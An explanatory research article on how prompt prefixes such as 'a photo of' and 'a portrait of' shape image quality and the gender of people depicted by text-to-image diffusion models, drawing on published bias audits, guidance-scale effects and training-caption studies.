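# Prompt prefixes in text-to-image models: effects on image quality and on the people depicted

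## What a prompt prefix is and why audits use one

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Two early and much-studied examples are DALL-E 2, which OpenAI released in April 2022, and Stable Diffusion, an open-source model. A prompt prefix is the few words at the start of a prompt that name the kind of picture, such as "a photo of", "a portrait of" or "a headshot of".

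Prefixes matter most to researchers who audit these models for demographic bias. They might request a hundred pictures of a nurse without mentioning gender or ethnicity, then count how often each gender and ethnicity appears. They usually choose a prefix for practical reasons, because some prefixes produce clear photographs of faces and others produce drawings, distant figures or no person at all.

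### How one prompt gives many pictures

DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion are both diffusion models. As Li, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, explain, developers train such a model by adding random noise to images and having a neural network predict the noise. Generation runs the other way. The program starts from pure random numbers, the network estimates the noise in them, the program subtracts the estimate, and the cycle repeats until a clean image remains. The prompt comes in through a text encoder, the part of the model that converts words into numbers. Kim, Kim and Baik (2026), in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, set out the ingredients of a single step, which amount to:

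$$x_{t-1} = f(x_t, \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, e))$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy picture at step $t$ (which counts down to zero), $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise, $e$ is the encoded prompt and $f$ is the rule for removing the noise. Since $e$ is an input at every step, a different prefix can change the picture from the first step on.

The seed is the number that fixes the starting noise. The same model with the same settings, prompt and seed should give the same picture, and a new seed gives a new one. The prompt "a nurse" therefore produces a distribution of pictures, one for each seed, and an audit estimates the make-up of that distribution from a sample.

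### The parts of a prompt

In the prompt "a portrait photo of a nurse at work", the prefix is "a portrait photo of", which specifies a medium (a photograph) and a framing (a portrait). The subject noun, the word for the person depicted, is "a nurse". The suffix is whatever follows the subject noun, here "at work".

Replacing "nurse" with a blank gives a template, "a portrait photo of a [occupation] at work". *CHiLS* (2023), a paper on image classification, uses the term for any caption-like phrase with room for a class name. A template in this sense includes the prefix and any suffix, so two studies can share a prefix and still use different templates. This matters because a suffix can also affect how the picture looks. "Portrait" suggests a face filling the frame, while "at work" suggests a room, tools and perhaps other people.

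### Where "a photo of a" comes from

The formula became standard with CLIP, an image-recognition program that OpenAI published in 2021. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, which were trained on captioned images to match captions to pictures. To classify a photograph, a user encodes every candidate label as text and picks the label whose encoding is closest to that of the image.

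Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, found two problems with bare labels. First, labels can be ambiguous. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and "boxer" in a collection of pet pictures means a dog but could also mean an athlete. Second, captions in CLIP's training data rarely consist of a single word. They therefore used the template "A photo of a {label}.", which they judged a good default and which raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3%. They also adapted the template to the images, adding "a type of pet" after the label for pet breeds and writing variants of "a satellite photo of a {label}" for satellite images. On ImageNet, they averaged the text encodings of 80 templates.

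CLIP matches these words to a picture that already exists, but at the start of a prompt for an image generator, the same words are an instruction to make a photograph.

Although CLIP's prompts used a prefix, most of the prompts on record from OpenAI's own bias tests of DALL-E 2 have none. Press reports took several examples from the "Risks and Limitations" document that accompanied the model in April 2022. *No quick fix*, an NBC News article on the site of America's Black Holocaust Museum, describes OpenAI's example captions "a builder", which gave only men, and "a flight attendant", which gave only women. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) took its pictures of lawyers and flight attendants from the same document, and Vice's *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist* described the results for "CEO".

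OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* used the bare prompt "a ceo" on two versions of GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI image generator. When OpenAI announced a fix for DALL·E 2 that July, in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, it gave the one-word prompt "firefighter" as its example. A news note on the same update, Weights & Biases' *New Improvements To DALL·E 2 Greatly Reduce Bias*, gives the prefixed prompts "A photo of a CEO" and "A portrait of a teacher", so such wording was in use by then.

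The first academic audits also varied in their prompts. Cho, Zala and Bansal (2022) used no prefix in *DALL-EVAL*, which they believed was the first evaluation of gender and skin tone bias in text-to-image models across such a range of prompts. They combined the template "a person who works as a [profession]" with 83 professions, repeated it with "a man" and "a woman", and added the three subjects on their own, for a total of 252 prompts. Bianchi and colleagues (2023) used a wider variety of prompts, containing traits, occupations or objects, with and without demographic words, and found stereotyped pictures from every kind. Stable Diffusion became a common subject for practical reasons. According to the University of Washington, Aylin Caliskan's team chose it for a study partly because it is open source and its training data are available, unlike DALL-E's.

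### Why auditors add a prefix

Two audits from 2023 report that their prefixes were chosen by trial. In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Naik and Nushi (2023) tried "a picture of a", "a portrait of a", "a photo of a" and a plain "a" before the subject. They wanted actual human faces rather than drawings or unrelated content, and prominent faces rather than ones that were covered, blurred or far away. "A portrait of a" worked best on DALL-E 2 and "a photo of a" on Stable Diffusion v1, so they used a different prefix for each model.

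Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) report in a footnote to *Stable Bias* that they tried "Photo of", "Photograph of", "Portrait of" and "Close up of", among others, and kept "Photo portrait of" because it "gave the most realistic results". The first version of their paper, from March 2023, shows the average face for "Photo portrait of a CEO" and for "Photo portrait of a social worker". Averaging faces this way requires a usable face in nearly every picture.

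Faces matter this much because the labelling depends on them. FairFace, a widely used attribute classifier, assigns a perceived gender, race or age to faces that a detector has already found. Cho and colleagues estimated skin tone from facial landmarks after correcting for the lighting. Kim and colleagues exclude images without a detected face from their fairness scores. A painting of a nurse seen from behind takes as much computation to generate as a headshot but may add no data to the audit.

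These reasons are sensible, but they concern only whether a picture is usable. A prefix could pass both tests and still change who appears in the picture, for example by shifting the balance of women and men. Two teams with much the same aim, working on overlapping models in the same year, also chose three different prefixes between them.

### The wordings side by side

Later studies mostly took their prefix from earlier work or used several. Li and colleagues tested a way to make Stable Diffusion show women and men equally often. They prompted it with 36 professions, using five prefixes for each ("an image of", "a picture of", "a photo of", "a headshot of" and "a portrait of"). They then repeated the test with "successful" before the profession, a word that often leads to pictures of men. They made 150 images per profession, which is 30 per prefix if they divided them evenly, and reported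 one pooled figure for each profession in their results table.

*Beyond Content* (Saeed, Raza and colleagues, 2025) studied whether a noun's grammatical gender affects the people shown in generated images. The researchers wrote four templates to check that an effect survived rewording and to get one person per image. The table below shows two of them. Of the other two, one begins "A portrait of one individual" and ends with "focused on their task", and the other begins "A close-up portrait of just one person" and ends with "in an outdoor setting".

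In July 2026, Kim and colleagues used the prompt "Photo portrait of a {profession}, a person" and described their setup as standard in recent fairness work. Luccioni and colleagues had arrived at the same prefix by trial three years earlier. Elsewhere in their paper, Kim and colleagues give "a photo of a CEO" as their example of a neutral prompt, as if the two wordings were interchangeable.

| Study | Prefix | Subject noun | Suffix | Models | Compared with |
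|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | none | "a ceo" | none | two GLIDE models | the model trained on unfiltered data |
| Cho and colleagues | none | "a person", "a man" or "a woman" | "who works as a/an [profession]" | Stable Diffusion and other open models | parity |
| Naik and Nushi | "a portrait of" | "a [prompt]" | none | DALL-E 2 | US workforce |
| Naik and Nushi | "a photo of" | "a [prompt]" | none | Stable Diffusion v1 | US workforce |
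| Luccioni and colleagues, professions | "Photo portrait of" | "a [profession]" | none | Stable Diffusion v1.4 and v2, DALL-E 2 | US workforce |
| Luccioni and colleagues, identities | "Photo portrait of" | "a [ethnicity] [gender]" | "at work" | the same three | (reference set) |
| Li and colleagues | five: image, picture, photo, headshot, portrait | "a [profession]" | none | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | parity |
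| Saeed and colleagues, template 1 | "A photo of the face of" | "a single human" | "representing [NOUN] engaged at work" | DALL-E 3, Ideogram v3, Flux Pro 1.1 | the same noun in English and Chinese |
| Saeed and colleagues, template 3 | "A photo of the face of" | "a sole human" | "depicting a [NOUN] smiling" | the same three | the same |
| Kim and colleagues | "Photo portrait of" | "a {profession}" | ", a person" | Stable Diffusion v2.1 | parity |

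Luccioni and colleagues added "at work" only to the prompts that named an ethnicity and gender. They did this to make the two sets easier to compare, since pictures of professions often show a workplace anyway. As a result, the two sets of prompts differ in more than the subject noun.

### From prompt to percentage

An audit turns wording into a number in a few steps, and Naik and Nushi's is a fairly typical case. They fixed a template and filled it with occupations. For each one they kept the first 50 images in which software detected a human being. Three paid annotators then labelled each image for perceived gender, race and age. If at least two agreed, that label stood, and if all three differed, the image dropped out. The last step is a proportion, the female share, which Saeed and colleagues define as

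$$\text{female share} = \frac{F}{F + M}$$

where $F$ and $M$ are the numbers of images labelled female and male. Images with neither label are missing from the denominator. Suppose 50 pictures yield 30 men, 15 women and 5 that nobody can label: the female share is 15 out of 45, or 33%, where a count over all 50 pictures would give 30%. The labels describe how a figure looks, since an invented person has no gender identity to get right or wrong.

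Audits vary in how they analyze the images. Saeed and colleagues replaced the annotators with three vision-language models, programs that answer questions about images, and required two of the three to agree. Such models make errors, which may depend on the kind of picture. Luccioni and colleagues had one program caption the pictures and another answer a question about the person's appearance, then counted how often the words for "woman" and "man" appeared. This avoided assigning a gender to each image.

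Sample sizes range from nine images per prompt (Cho and colleagues) to 100 per profession, repeated over five runs (Kim and colleagues). If a prompt produces women half the time, the standard error of the female share is about 17 percentage points with nine images, 7 with fifty and 5 with a hundred. Nine images therefore give only a very rough estimate for a single profession, though an average over 83 professions is much more precise.

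To interpret the share of images that show women, an auditor needs a baseline. One option is parity, an equal split between the groups. Cho and colleagues and Li and colleagues both measure how far a model departs from parity. Li and colleagues use a score that runs from 0 for an even split to 1 when every image falls in one group. Stable Diffusion scored 0.92 for doctors, which corresponds to 96% of the images showing one gender.

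Audits can also compare a model's pictures with the workforce. Luccioni and colleagues found that women made up 20% of the gendered mentions in captions of DALL-E 2's pictures, averaged over 146 professions, compared with 47% of workers in US labour statistics. Naik and Nushi found a correlation of 0.84 between the share of women in DALL-E 2's pictures of an occupation and the official share, but the two were within five percentage points of each other for only eight of 43 occupations. They add that matching the workforce would not make a model fair, because the workforce reflects bias too, and the statistics cover only the United States.

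Comparing a model's output with its training images can show whether the model has exaggerated an imbalance that it learned. Saeed and colleagues cite work by Seshadri and others that did this with Stable Diffusion and found that the model amplified imbalances. OpenAI ran a related test on GLIDE, comparing a model trained on unfiltered images with one trained after violent and sexual content had been filtered out. For "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, and the filtered one produced almost only men.

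Most of the models in the table have successors. Luccioni and colleagues chose Stable Diffusion v1.4 and v2 and DALL-E 2 as the state of the art in early 2023. DALL-E 3 followed that October, and OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 system card* (2023) reports that it produces better images and follows captions more closely. Later versions of Stable Diffusion include SDXL and 3.5, although Kim and colleagues were still using v2.1 in 2026. The newest models in the table are the three that Saeed and colleagues tested in their August 2025 study. Auditors chose "a portrait of" and "Photo portrait of" to get clear faces from models that often failed to produce them, and newer models may not need these prefixes.

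## How a prefix changes the picture inside the model

The prompt "a portrait of a lawyer" does not mention gender, yet the lawyer in the picture usually looks like a man or a woman. The model's design allows the word "portrait" to influence the lawyer's apparent gender. If the word favours one gender, the training captions are probably the reason.

### From words to vectors

Stable Diffusion's text encoder first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed dictionary. The encoder then looks up a list of numbers, or vector, for each token, as Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. A neural network called a transformer processes the vectors together. *STEDiff* (2026) describes the sequence as a start token, the words, an end token, and then more end tokens as padding, up to 77 positions. "A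 portrait of a lawyer" fills seven positions, and the other 70 are padding.

In the CLIP encoders of the Stable Diffusion family, the transformer computes each token's vector only from that token and the ones before it (*TIE*, 2026). "Portrait" is in position 3, so it can affect its own vector and the 74 after it, including the vector for "lawyer".

If a user changes "portrait" to "photo", the vectors for the start token and the first "a" stay the same, but the other 75 can all change. Adding the suffix "at work" changes only the vectors after "lawyer" and leaves the vector for "lawyer" itself unchanged.

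A prefix seems to change the meaning of the noun after it only slightly. *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)* (2024) finds that the earliest words in a prompt accumulate the most influence, because every later vector contains some of their information. In "a cat and a dog", the vector for "dog" contains some information from "cat". However, *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) describes the information that "Church" picks up from the surrounding words in "An image of Church" as weak.

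The padding also carries information from the prompt because it comes after it. When Yu and colleagues blanked out any single word's vector and regenerated the picture, the overall content stayed intact. Blanking out padding vectors had a negligible effect. Yet *STEDiff* reports that a single end token is enough to produce a similar image. These results are compatible if the encoder stores the same information in many places, so that losing one copy changes little and keeping one is often enough. In that case, deleting the vector for "portrait" would not remove the prefix's influence, since later vectors also carry its information.

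Yu and colleagues also swapped the padding vectors of two prompts while keeping the word vectors, which transferred the style of one picture to the content of the other. A prefix is largely a request for a style, so the padding vectors may carry much of its effect.

Before the model generates a picture, the text vector of a gender-neutral prompt can already be closer to that of one gendered version than the other. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2023) compared 418 captions containing "person" or "people" with feminine and masculine versions of each, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, the neutral captions had a similarity of 0.931 to the masculine versions and 0.909 to the feminine ones. After denoising from the same seed, the similarities were 0.798 and 0.770.

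*LightFair* (2025) links such distances to the gender split in the generated pictures. For 80 occupations, it measured how much closer the text vector was to images of one gender than to images of the other, then generated 500 pictures per occupation. The more unequal the distances were, the more uneven the gender split was. If this also holds when the prefix changes and the occupation stays fixed, a small shift in the vectors could change the share of women in the pictures. That is an extrapolation, because both experiments varied the words for the person.

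### From vectors to a picture

The 77 vectors enter the denoising network through its cross-attention layers. At each step, each of these layers assigns every text vector a weight for each patch of the unfinished image, then adds the weighted mixture to that patch. Self-attention layers mix information between patches in a similar way, which helps keep the image consistent. The network works on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder turns into pixels after the last step.

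Most systems also exaggerate the effect of the prompt, using a technique that Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they randomly delete some captions, so that one network learns to denoise both with and without a prompt. During generation the program makes both predictions at every step and extrapolates from one past the other:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing) + s\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,e) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)]$$

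Here $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt and $s$ is the guidance scale. Setting $s=1$ gives the ordinary prediction, and higher values give pictures that are more typical of the prompt and less varied. (Ho and Salimans write the formula with $w = s-1$, so $w=0$ means no guidance.)

This can turn a weak association into a strong one. In the ideal case, guidance multiplies the probability of each picture by how strongly that picture suggests the prompt, raised to the power $s-1$. If gender were the only thing that varied between pictures, the odds of a woman rather than a man would become

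$$\text{odds}_{\text{guided}} = \frac{(\text{odds}_{\text{prompt}})^{s}}{(\text{odds}_{\text{empty}})^{s-1}}$$

Suppose the empty prompt produces images of women and men equally often, and a given prompt produces 45% women without guidance. With guidance at $s=4$, the share of women falls to 31%.

Real pictures vary in far more than gender, and Ho and Salimans point out that a trained network need not match the ideal, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the change in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*. (This team, which is different from Kim, Kim and Baik, calls its method StayFair.) They first trained a small model on coloured digits, using colour in place of gender and varying the red share from 20% to 80% across the digits. Without guidance, the generated shares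 were about two percentage points from the training shares, and the gap widened as they raised the guidance scale. They then tested 33 occupations on FLUX.2, a 2025 model whose default scale is 4. Between scales of 1 and 5, an occupation's female share varied by 15.9 percentage points on average.

The formula also implies a tipping point at the female share that the empty prompt would give. Guidance lowers an occupation's female share if it starts below that point and raises it if it starts above. In the StayFair experiments, the tipping point was about 61% female for Stable Diffusion 3, 63% for FLUX.2, and below 50% for Stable Diffusion 1.5. So if one prefix put an occupation at 58% female on FLUX.2 and another put it at 68%, guidance would tend to lower the first share and raise the second.

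Kim and colleagues offer this as one explanation for their finding that four gender-neutral templates gave sharply different shares of women for the same occupation. Two of the templates differ only in their prefix ("A photo of the face of" and "A portrait photo of"). The other two share the prefix "A photo of" and differ in their suffix ("smiling" and ", at work"). The team chose its example occupations because the templates gave different results for them, so the examples show that wording can matter but not how often it does.

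Settings other than guidance also matter. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, kept trained models fixed and varied settings such as the guidance scale, the number of steps and the amount of fresh noise added during sampling. These choices could increase or reduce bias, so a prefix effect measured at one group of settings may be larger or smaller at another.

### Why a kind of picture can favour one gender

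Guidance exaggerates an existing bias that probably comes from the training data. The network learned what "portrait" means from pictures whose captions contain the word. These plausibly include many oil paintings, official photographs and studio pictures, while pictures captioned "photo of" may include more snapshots and news images. The two groups would then differ in medium, framing, period and formality, all of which can correlate with who is shown. For example, a lawyer in a nineteenth-century painting is almost certainly a man, so a prefix that makes such paintings more likely also makes men more likely.

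For a fixed subject noun, the relationship is

$$P(\text{female}\mid\text{prefix}) = \sum_k P(k\mid\text{prefix})\;P(\text{female}\mid k)$$

where $k$ runs over the types of picture. In words, the female share is the probability of each type given the prefix, times the female share within that type, summed over all types. Here is an invented example with two types, in which women make up 20% of the lawyers in formal portraits and 45% of those in casual photos.

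| Invented prefix | Formal portraits (20% female) | Casual photos (45% female) | Overall female share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| B | 10% | 90% | 42.5% |

Neither prefix changes the share of women within a type, so the whole 12.5-point gap comes from the mix of types. With two types, the gap equals the difference in the mix (50 points) times the difference in female share between the types (25 points). If either difference were zero, the prefix would have no effect through the mix. Guidance could widen the gap further. If the empty prompt gives an even split of women and men and $s=2$, the idealized odds formula changes 30% and 42.5% to about 16% and 35%.

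The example assumes that the female share within a type is the same for every prefix. That is doubtful for a CLIP encoder, because the prefix also changes the vector for "lawyer". A real prefix could change both the mix of types and the people within each type.

### What is known about the training captions

Putting real numbers into the formula would require counting how often "photo of" and "portrait of" occur in the training captions, and who appears in the images they describe. Nobody appears to have published such a count. According to *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), which compares training captions with generated images, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 were trained on the 2.3 billion English image-caption pairs in LAION-5B, a collection taken from the web.

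The closest evidence comes from a smaller collection, LAION-400M. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues used software to find and label about 200 million people in 107.5 million of its images. The software labelled about 42% of them male, 35% female, and the rest mixed or unclear.

They then took more than 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor" and "client". For each one, they found the captions containing the word, kept the images that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share showing women. They compared this with the female share in pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 made from the prompt "A picture of a [category]". A straight-line fit on the caption data explained 64% of the variation in the female share of pictures from version 1.1 and 63% from version 1.4.

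For words that name people, the other words that appear with them in captions are a good predictor of what the model draws. The same is probably true to some degree of words that name kinds of picture, but the study does not report on them. The same method would work for "portrait of", and the labels already exist.

Counting words in captions would only be a start. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) counted how often LAION-400M captions mention various concepts, but cautions that these counts do not measure how often a caption describes something visible in the picture. A count of "portrait of" would miss a portrait captioned with only the sitter's name. The captions are also often unlike prompts. In a sample of 20 million from LAION-400M, *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that the most repeated were "Patent Drawing" (10,027 copies),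 which names a kind of picture that seldom shows people, and "Throw Pillow" (3,246).

Machine-written descriptions might fill the gap. Girrbach and colleagues generated one for each labelled person, and some include the framing. One describes a woman in a dark blazer in what appears to be a professional headshot. Researchers could use these descriptions to sort the images by type, then estimate the female share within each type.

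### Where the model settles gender

Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, looked for the part of a diffusion model's network that determines details the prompt leaves open. They generated pictures from prompts such as "a photo of a person", saved the network's internal values after each layer at each step, and used a classifier to label each finished picture. For every layer and step, they then fitted a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts the label from the saved values. If a probe is accurate, the values at that layer and step already contain enough information to predict the outcome.

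In Stable Diffusion 1.5, probes for gender were much more accurate after self-attention layers than after cross-attention layers, and were most accurate near the middle of the network. Their accuracy was low in the early steps and rose later.

A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use to produce the picture, so the team also pushed the model's internal values towards "woman" or "man", choosing the direction at random, and measured how far the resulting pictures were from a target distribution. The original model scored 0.564 for gender, which corresponds to roughly 90% of one gender if the target is an even split. Steering after cross-attention layers reduced the score to 0.365 (about 76%), and steering after self-attention layers in the same blocks reduced it to 0.085 (about 56%). Steering after self-attention layers also worked better for age and race.

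Retraining the layers gave more mixed results. Retraining self-attention worked better for gender (0.463 against 0.535 for cross-attention), but retraining cross-attention worked better for age and race. The steering results are good evidence that self-attention layers are an effective place to change the gender of the person depicted, but weaker evidence that only those layers determine it.

The approach also worked in newer models. In FLUX, steering ten layers raised the share of women from 61% to 98% or, when steered the other way, the share of men from 39% to 95%.

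Zaleska and colleagues suggest that the gender of the person depicted originates in the starting noise. "A photo of a person" contains no gender word for cross-attention to pass on, they argue, so self-attention must combine chance cues, such as a hairstyle in one patch and lipstick in another, into one coherent person. Even if this hypothesis is right, a prefix could still matter without naming a gender. OpenAI's GLIDE models produced more men than women for "a ceo", which contains no gender word either. The simplest reading is that the prompt, including any prefix, determines what fraction of seeds produce a woman, and the seed determines which picture appears.

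The order in which an image forms fits the picture-type formula. *LightFair* reports that coarse structure forms in the early steps, and the finer detail that distinguishes attributes such as gender forms later. Framing is coarse structure, so the model may determine the type of picture before the person's gender. Probing each prefix separately could test this. Zaleska and colleagues used prompts including "a headshot of a person" and "portrait photo of a person", but pooled them rather than comparing them.

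### Newer encoders and machine-written captions

Many newer models encode the prompt with a language model. Stable Diffusion 3 adds T5 to its two CLIP encoders, and FLUX.2 [klein], the version used in the StayFair experiments, uses Qwen, a chat model. Qwen processes the prompt from left to right, as CLIP does, so a word can affect only the words after it. In T5 every word can affect every other, so "lawyer" can also alter the vector for an earlier "portrait".

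*DiT-Air* (2025) tested this difference within CLIP by training a one-way and a two-way version of the encoder. The two-way version gave better pictures that matched their prompts more closely. The comparison did not cover demographics, but a prefix can still influence the noun in a two-way encoder.

In the StayFair experiments, Kim and colleagues found that some templates gave different results from others on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2 as well as on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so wording still matters with the newer encoders. The experiments cannot show whether the encoder made the effect larger or smaller, because the three models also differ in training data and design. A language model used as the encoder might treat "a photo of" and "a picture of" as near-synonyms, which would reduce the effect, or it might make headshots more reliable when the prompt specifies one, which would increase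 it. Some services also place a system prompt, a standing instruction to the model, before the user's words.

Developers are also replacing the web captions used in training with descriptions written by a model, which can be very long. *Back into Plato's Cave* used a Gemini model to caption a research collection of a million images, and the captions averaged 478 words. The effect on prefixes described here is conjecture. If the captioning model always names the medium and framing, a prefix should select its type of picture more precisely. In the invented example, if prefix A gave formal portraits 95% of the time instead of 60%, the female share would drop from 30% to about 21%. But if the captioning model called every picture of a face a portrait, including holiday snapshots, the word would lose its connection with formal pictures and the effect would shrink. Training the same model twice,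 once on each kind of caption, would show which happens.

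## What a prefix does to image quality

Auditors who chose a prefix to get realistic pictures or clear faces were selecting for image quality, but a prefix that improves one aspect of quality can make another worse.

### Four kinds of quality

Realism is how closely generated pictures resemble real photographs. The usual measure, Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the average and spread of features that an image-recognition network extracts from each set. A lower score means a closer resemblance. *Diversity is Definitely Needed* (Shipard, Wiliem and colleagues, 2023) gives a score of 16 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a standard photo collection, and about 50 for real photographs overlaid with 25% noise.

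Aesthetic appeal is how attractive people find a picture. Researchers often estimate it with the LAION aesthetic predictor, a small network that scores an image from its CLIP encoding. As *ReNO* (2024) points out, the predictor never receives the prompt, so a beautiful picture of the wrong thing can score well.

Fidelity is how well the picture matches the prompt. CLIPScore measures it as the similarity between CLIP's encodings of the picture and the text. Other tests use software to check whether particular objects appear in the picture.

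Variety is how much the pictures from one prompt differ. One measure is the spread of their features, and another is coverage. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) defines coverage as the fraction of real images with at least one generated image nearby. The paper pairs it with density, which counts how many generated images fall close to real ones. When density is high but coverage is low, each picture looks plausible but the set covers only a small part of the real range.

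Suppose an auditor changes "a nurse" to "a studio photo of a nurse". Realism should rise as cartoons disappear, and the lighting may make the pictures more attractive. Variety would probably fall, because paintings and hospital corridors disappear too. Fidelity to the prompt is harder to compare, because the prefix adds a requirement that the image must meet. A painting of a nurse matches the original prompt but not the prefixed one.

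### Recognizing pictures and making them

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports that the template "A photo of a {label}." raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points. Averaging 80 templates, including "A photo of a big {label}" and "A photo of a small {label}", added another 3.5 points. Across 36 datasets, better templates and averaging together raised accuracy by almost five points on average.

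It would be easy to conclude that "a photo of" is a good way to start any prompt. But CLIP is choosing between labels:

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_c \; \cos\big(v(\text{image}),\, u(\text{prefix} + c)\big)$$

Here $v$ encodes the image, $u$ encodes the text and $c$ runs over the candidate labels. The image is fixed and every label gets the same prefix. Anything the prefix adds equally to all the scores cancels out, so the prefix helps only if it raises the right label's score relative to the others. An image generator has no competing labels, so nothing cancels, and anything the prefix adds can appear in the picture.

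CLIP averages the 80 encodings into one, which smooths out the quirks of each template. When an auditor spreads 80 templates over a batch of generated images, nothing is averaged, so the quirks stay in the sample and make it more varied.

*Fake it till you make it* (Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues, 2022) used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate training images for a classifier, then tested the classifier on real photographs. The advantage of "a photo of" reversed. Prompts with the class name alone produced a better classifier than "a photo of a" plus the name. But the bare name "papillon", a breed of dog in ImageNet, produced butterflies, and "pirate ship" tended to produce cartoons.

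### Rephrasing and bad grammar

In *Design Guidelines for Prompt Engineering Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Liu and Chilton (2021) tested whether phrasing matters when the keywords stay much the same. They used VQGAN+CLIP, an early system that adjusts an image over hundreds of steps to bring it closer to the prompt. They combined 12 subjects with 12 styles and phrased each combination in nine ways, such as "a painting of love in the abstract style" and "love abstract art". Two people with art backgrounds then marked any picture in each set of nine that was significantly better or worse than the rest.

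The phrasings made no significant difference (p = 0.55), and Liu and Chilton advised users to focus on keywords. However, the two raters agreed about as often as chance would predict (Cohen's kappa = 0.0013, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). With ratings this noisy, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. A second experiment varied only the seed and found significant differences, although agreement was still low (kappa = 0.13). If two prefixes are compared using one picture from each, any difference may therefore come from the seed.

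The models have also changed a great deal since Liu and Chilton's study. *SCHEMA for Gemini 3 Pro Image* (2026), a guide to prompting a recent Google model, describes the earlier ones as considerably less capable. Even if Liu and Chilton's result still holds, it doesn't make prefixes harmless, because "photo", "portrait" and "headshot" are keywords that name a medium or a framing, and only "a" and "of" are connecting words.

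A small test on Stable Diffusion 3, a 2024 model, has the same limitation. Eschner, Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models*, built a tool that assembles prompts from parts, and it sometimes produced garbled ones. They compared "picture that shows a person that shows a nurse" with "picture that shows a nurse", along with two similar pairs. The content stayed the same, but they judged that bad grammar may reduce image quality. They call the test exploratory, and it has example pictures but no quality scores. Both nurse prompts also start with the same prefix, so they differ in grammar but not in medium.

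### Bare names, one prefix or many

Shipard and colleagues came closer to testing the prefix itself. They also trained classifiers on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the class names from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy on real photographs.

| Prompt | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| "an image of a {class}" | 60.5% | 29.7% |
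| "{class}" | 62.3% | 26.4% |
| "a {medium} of a {class}", with ten media | 68.0% | 32.6% |

Removing "an image of a" (the prefix plus an article) seems to have helped slightly on CIFAR-10 and hurt on CIFAR-100. Shipard and colleagues suspect that ambiguous class names caused the drop. "Apple" produced some company logos, and "ray" produced sunbeams, stingrays and men. The ten media, which included photos, paintings, stick figures and 3D renderings, gave the best results in the table even though about 90% of the pictures were not realistic. This suggests that variety mattered more than realism for this purpose.

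The smaller differences are doubtful because a smoother way of shrinking the pictures raised the first row to 63.8% and 33.6% with no change of prompt. The paper implies, but does not clearly state, that the other two rows also used this method. If so, the bare name was worse on both collections, and varying the medium helped only on CIFAR-10.

In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured the trade-off directly. They generated 50 Stable Diffusion pictures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Their recognizability score, from 0 to 1, reflects how reliably an existing classifier identified the intended class. Their diversity score is the spread of features within a class. They also trained new classifiers on 1.3 million generated pictures per setting and tested them on real photographs.

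| Guidance scale | Prompts | Recognizability | Diversity | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | class name | 0.603 | 0.718 | 47.8% |
| 2 | 80 CLIP templates | 0.510 | 0.790 | 49.9% |
| 2 | class name and a caption | 0.573 | 0.757 | 55.0% |
| 7.5 | class name | 0.780 | 0.541 | 31.2% |
| 7.5 | 80 CLIP templates | 0.687 | 0.670 | 40.3% |
| 7.5 | class name and a caption | 0.725 | 0.632 | 40.4% |

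At both guidance scales, the 80 templates made the pictures more varied and harder to recognize. At a scale of 2, the templates also worsened the FID score from 2.59 to 3.44, meaning the pictures were less like ImageNet's photographs by that measure, but a classifier trained on those pictures performed slightly better.

The guidance scale affected diversity more than the templates did. Raising it from 2 to 7.5 reduced the diversity of the class-name pictures by 0.177, while switching to 80 templates at a scale of 2 increased diversity by 0.072. *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023) finds that weakening the prompt's influence to gain variety can make pictures less coherent and accurate.

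Wording also seems to matter more when guidance is strong. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the templates added 0.129 to diversity, nearly twice as much as at 2. Sariyildiz and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they added definitions, broader categories or backgrounds after the class name. Accuracy ranged from 43.1% to 51.5% across four prompts at a scale of 7.5, but only from 63.1% to 64.8% at 2. Since 7.5 is Stable Diffusion's default, an audit that uses it may be unusually sensitive to its template.

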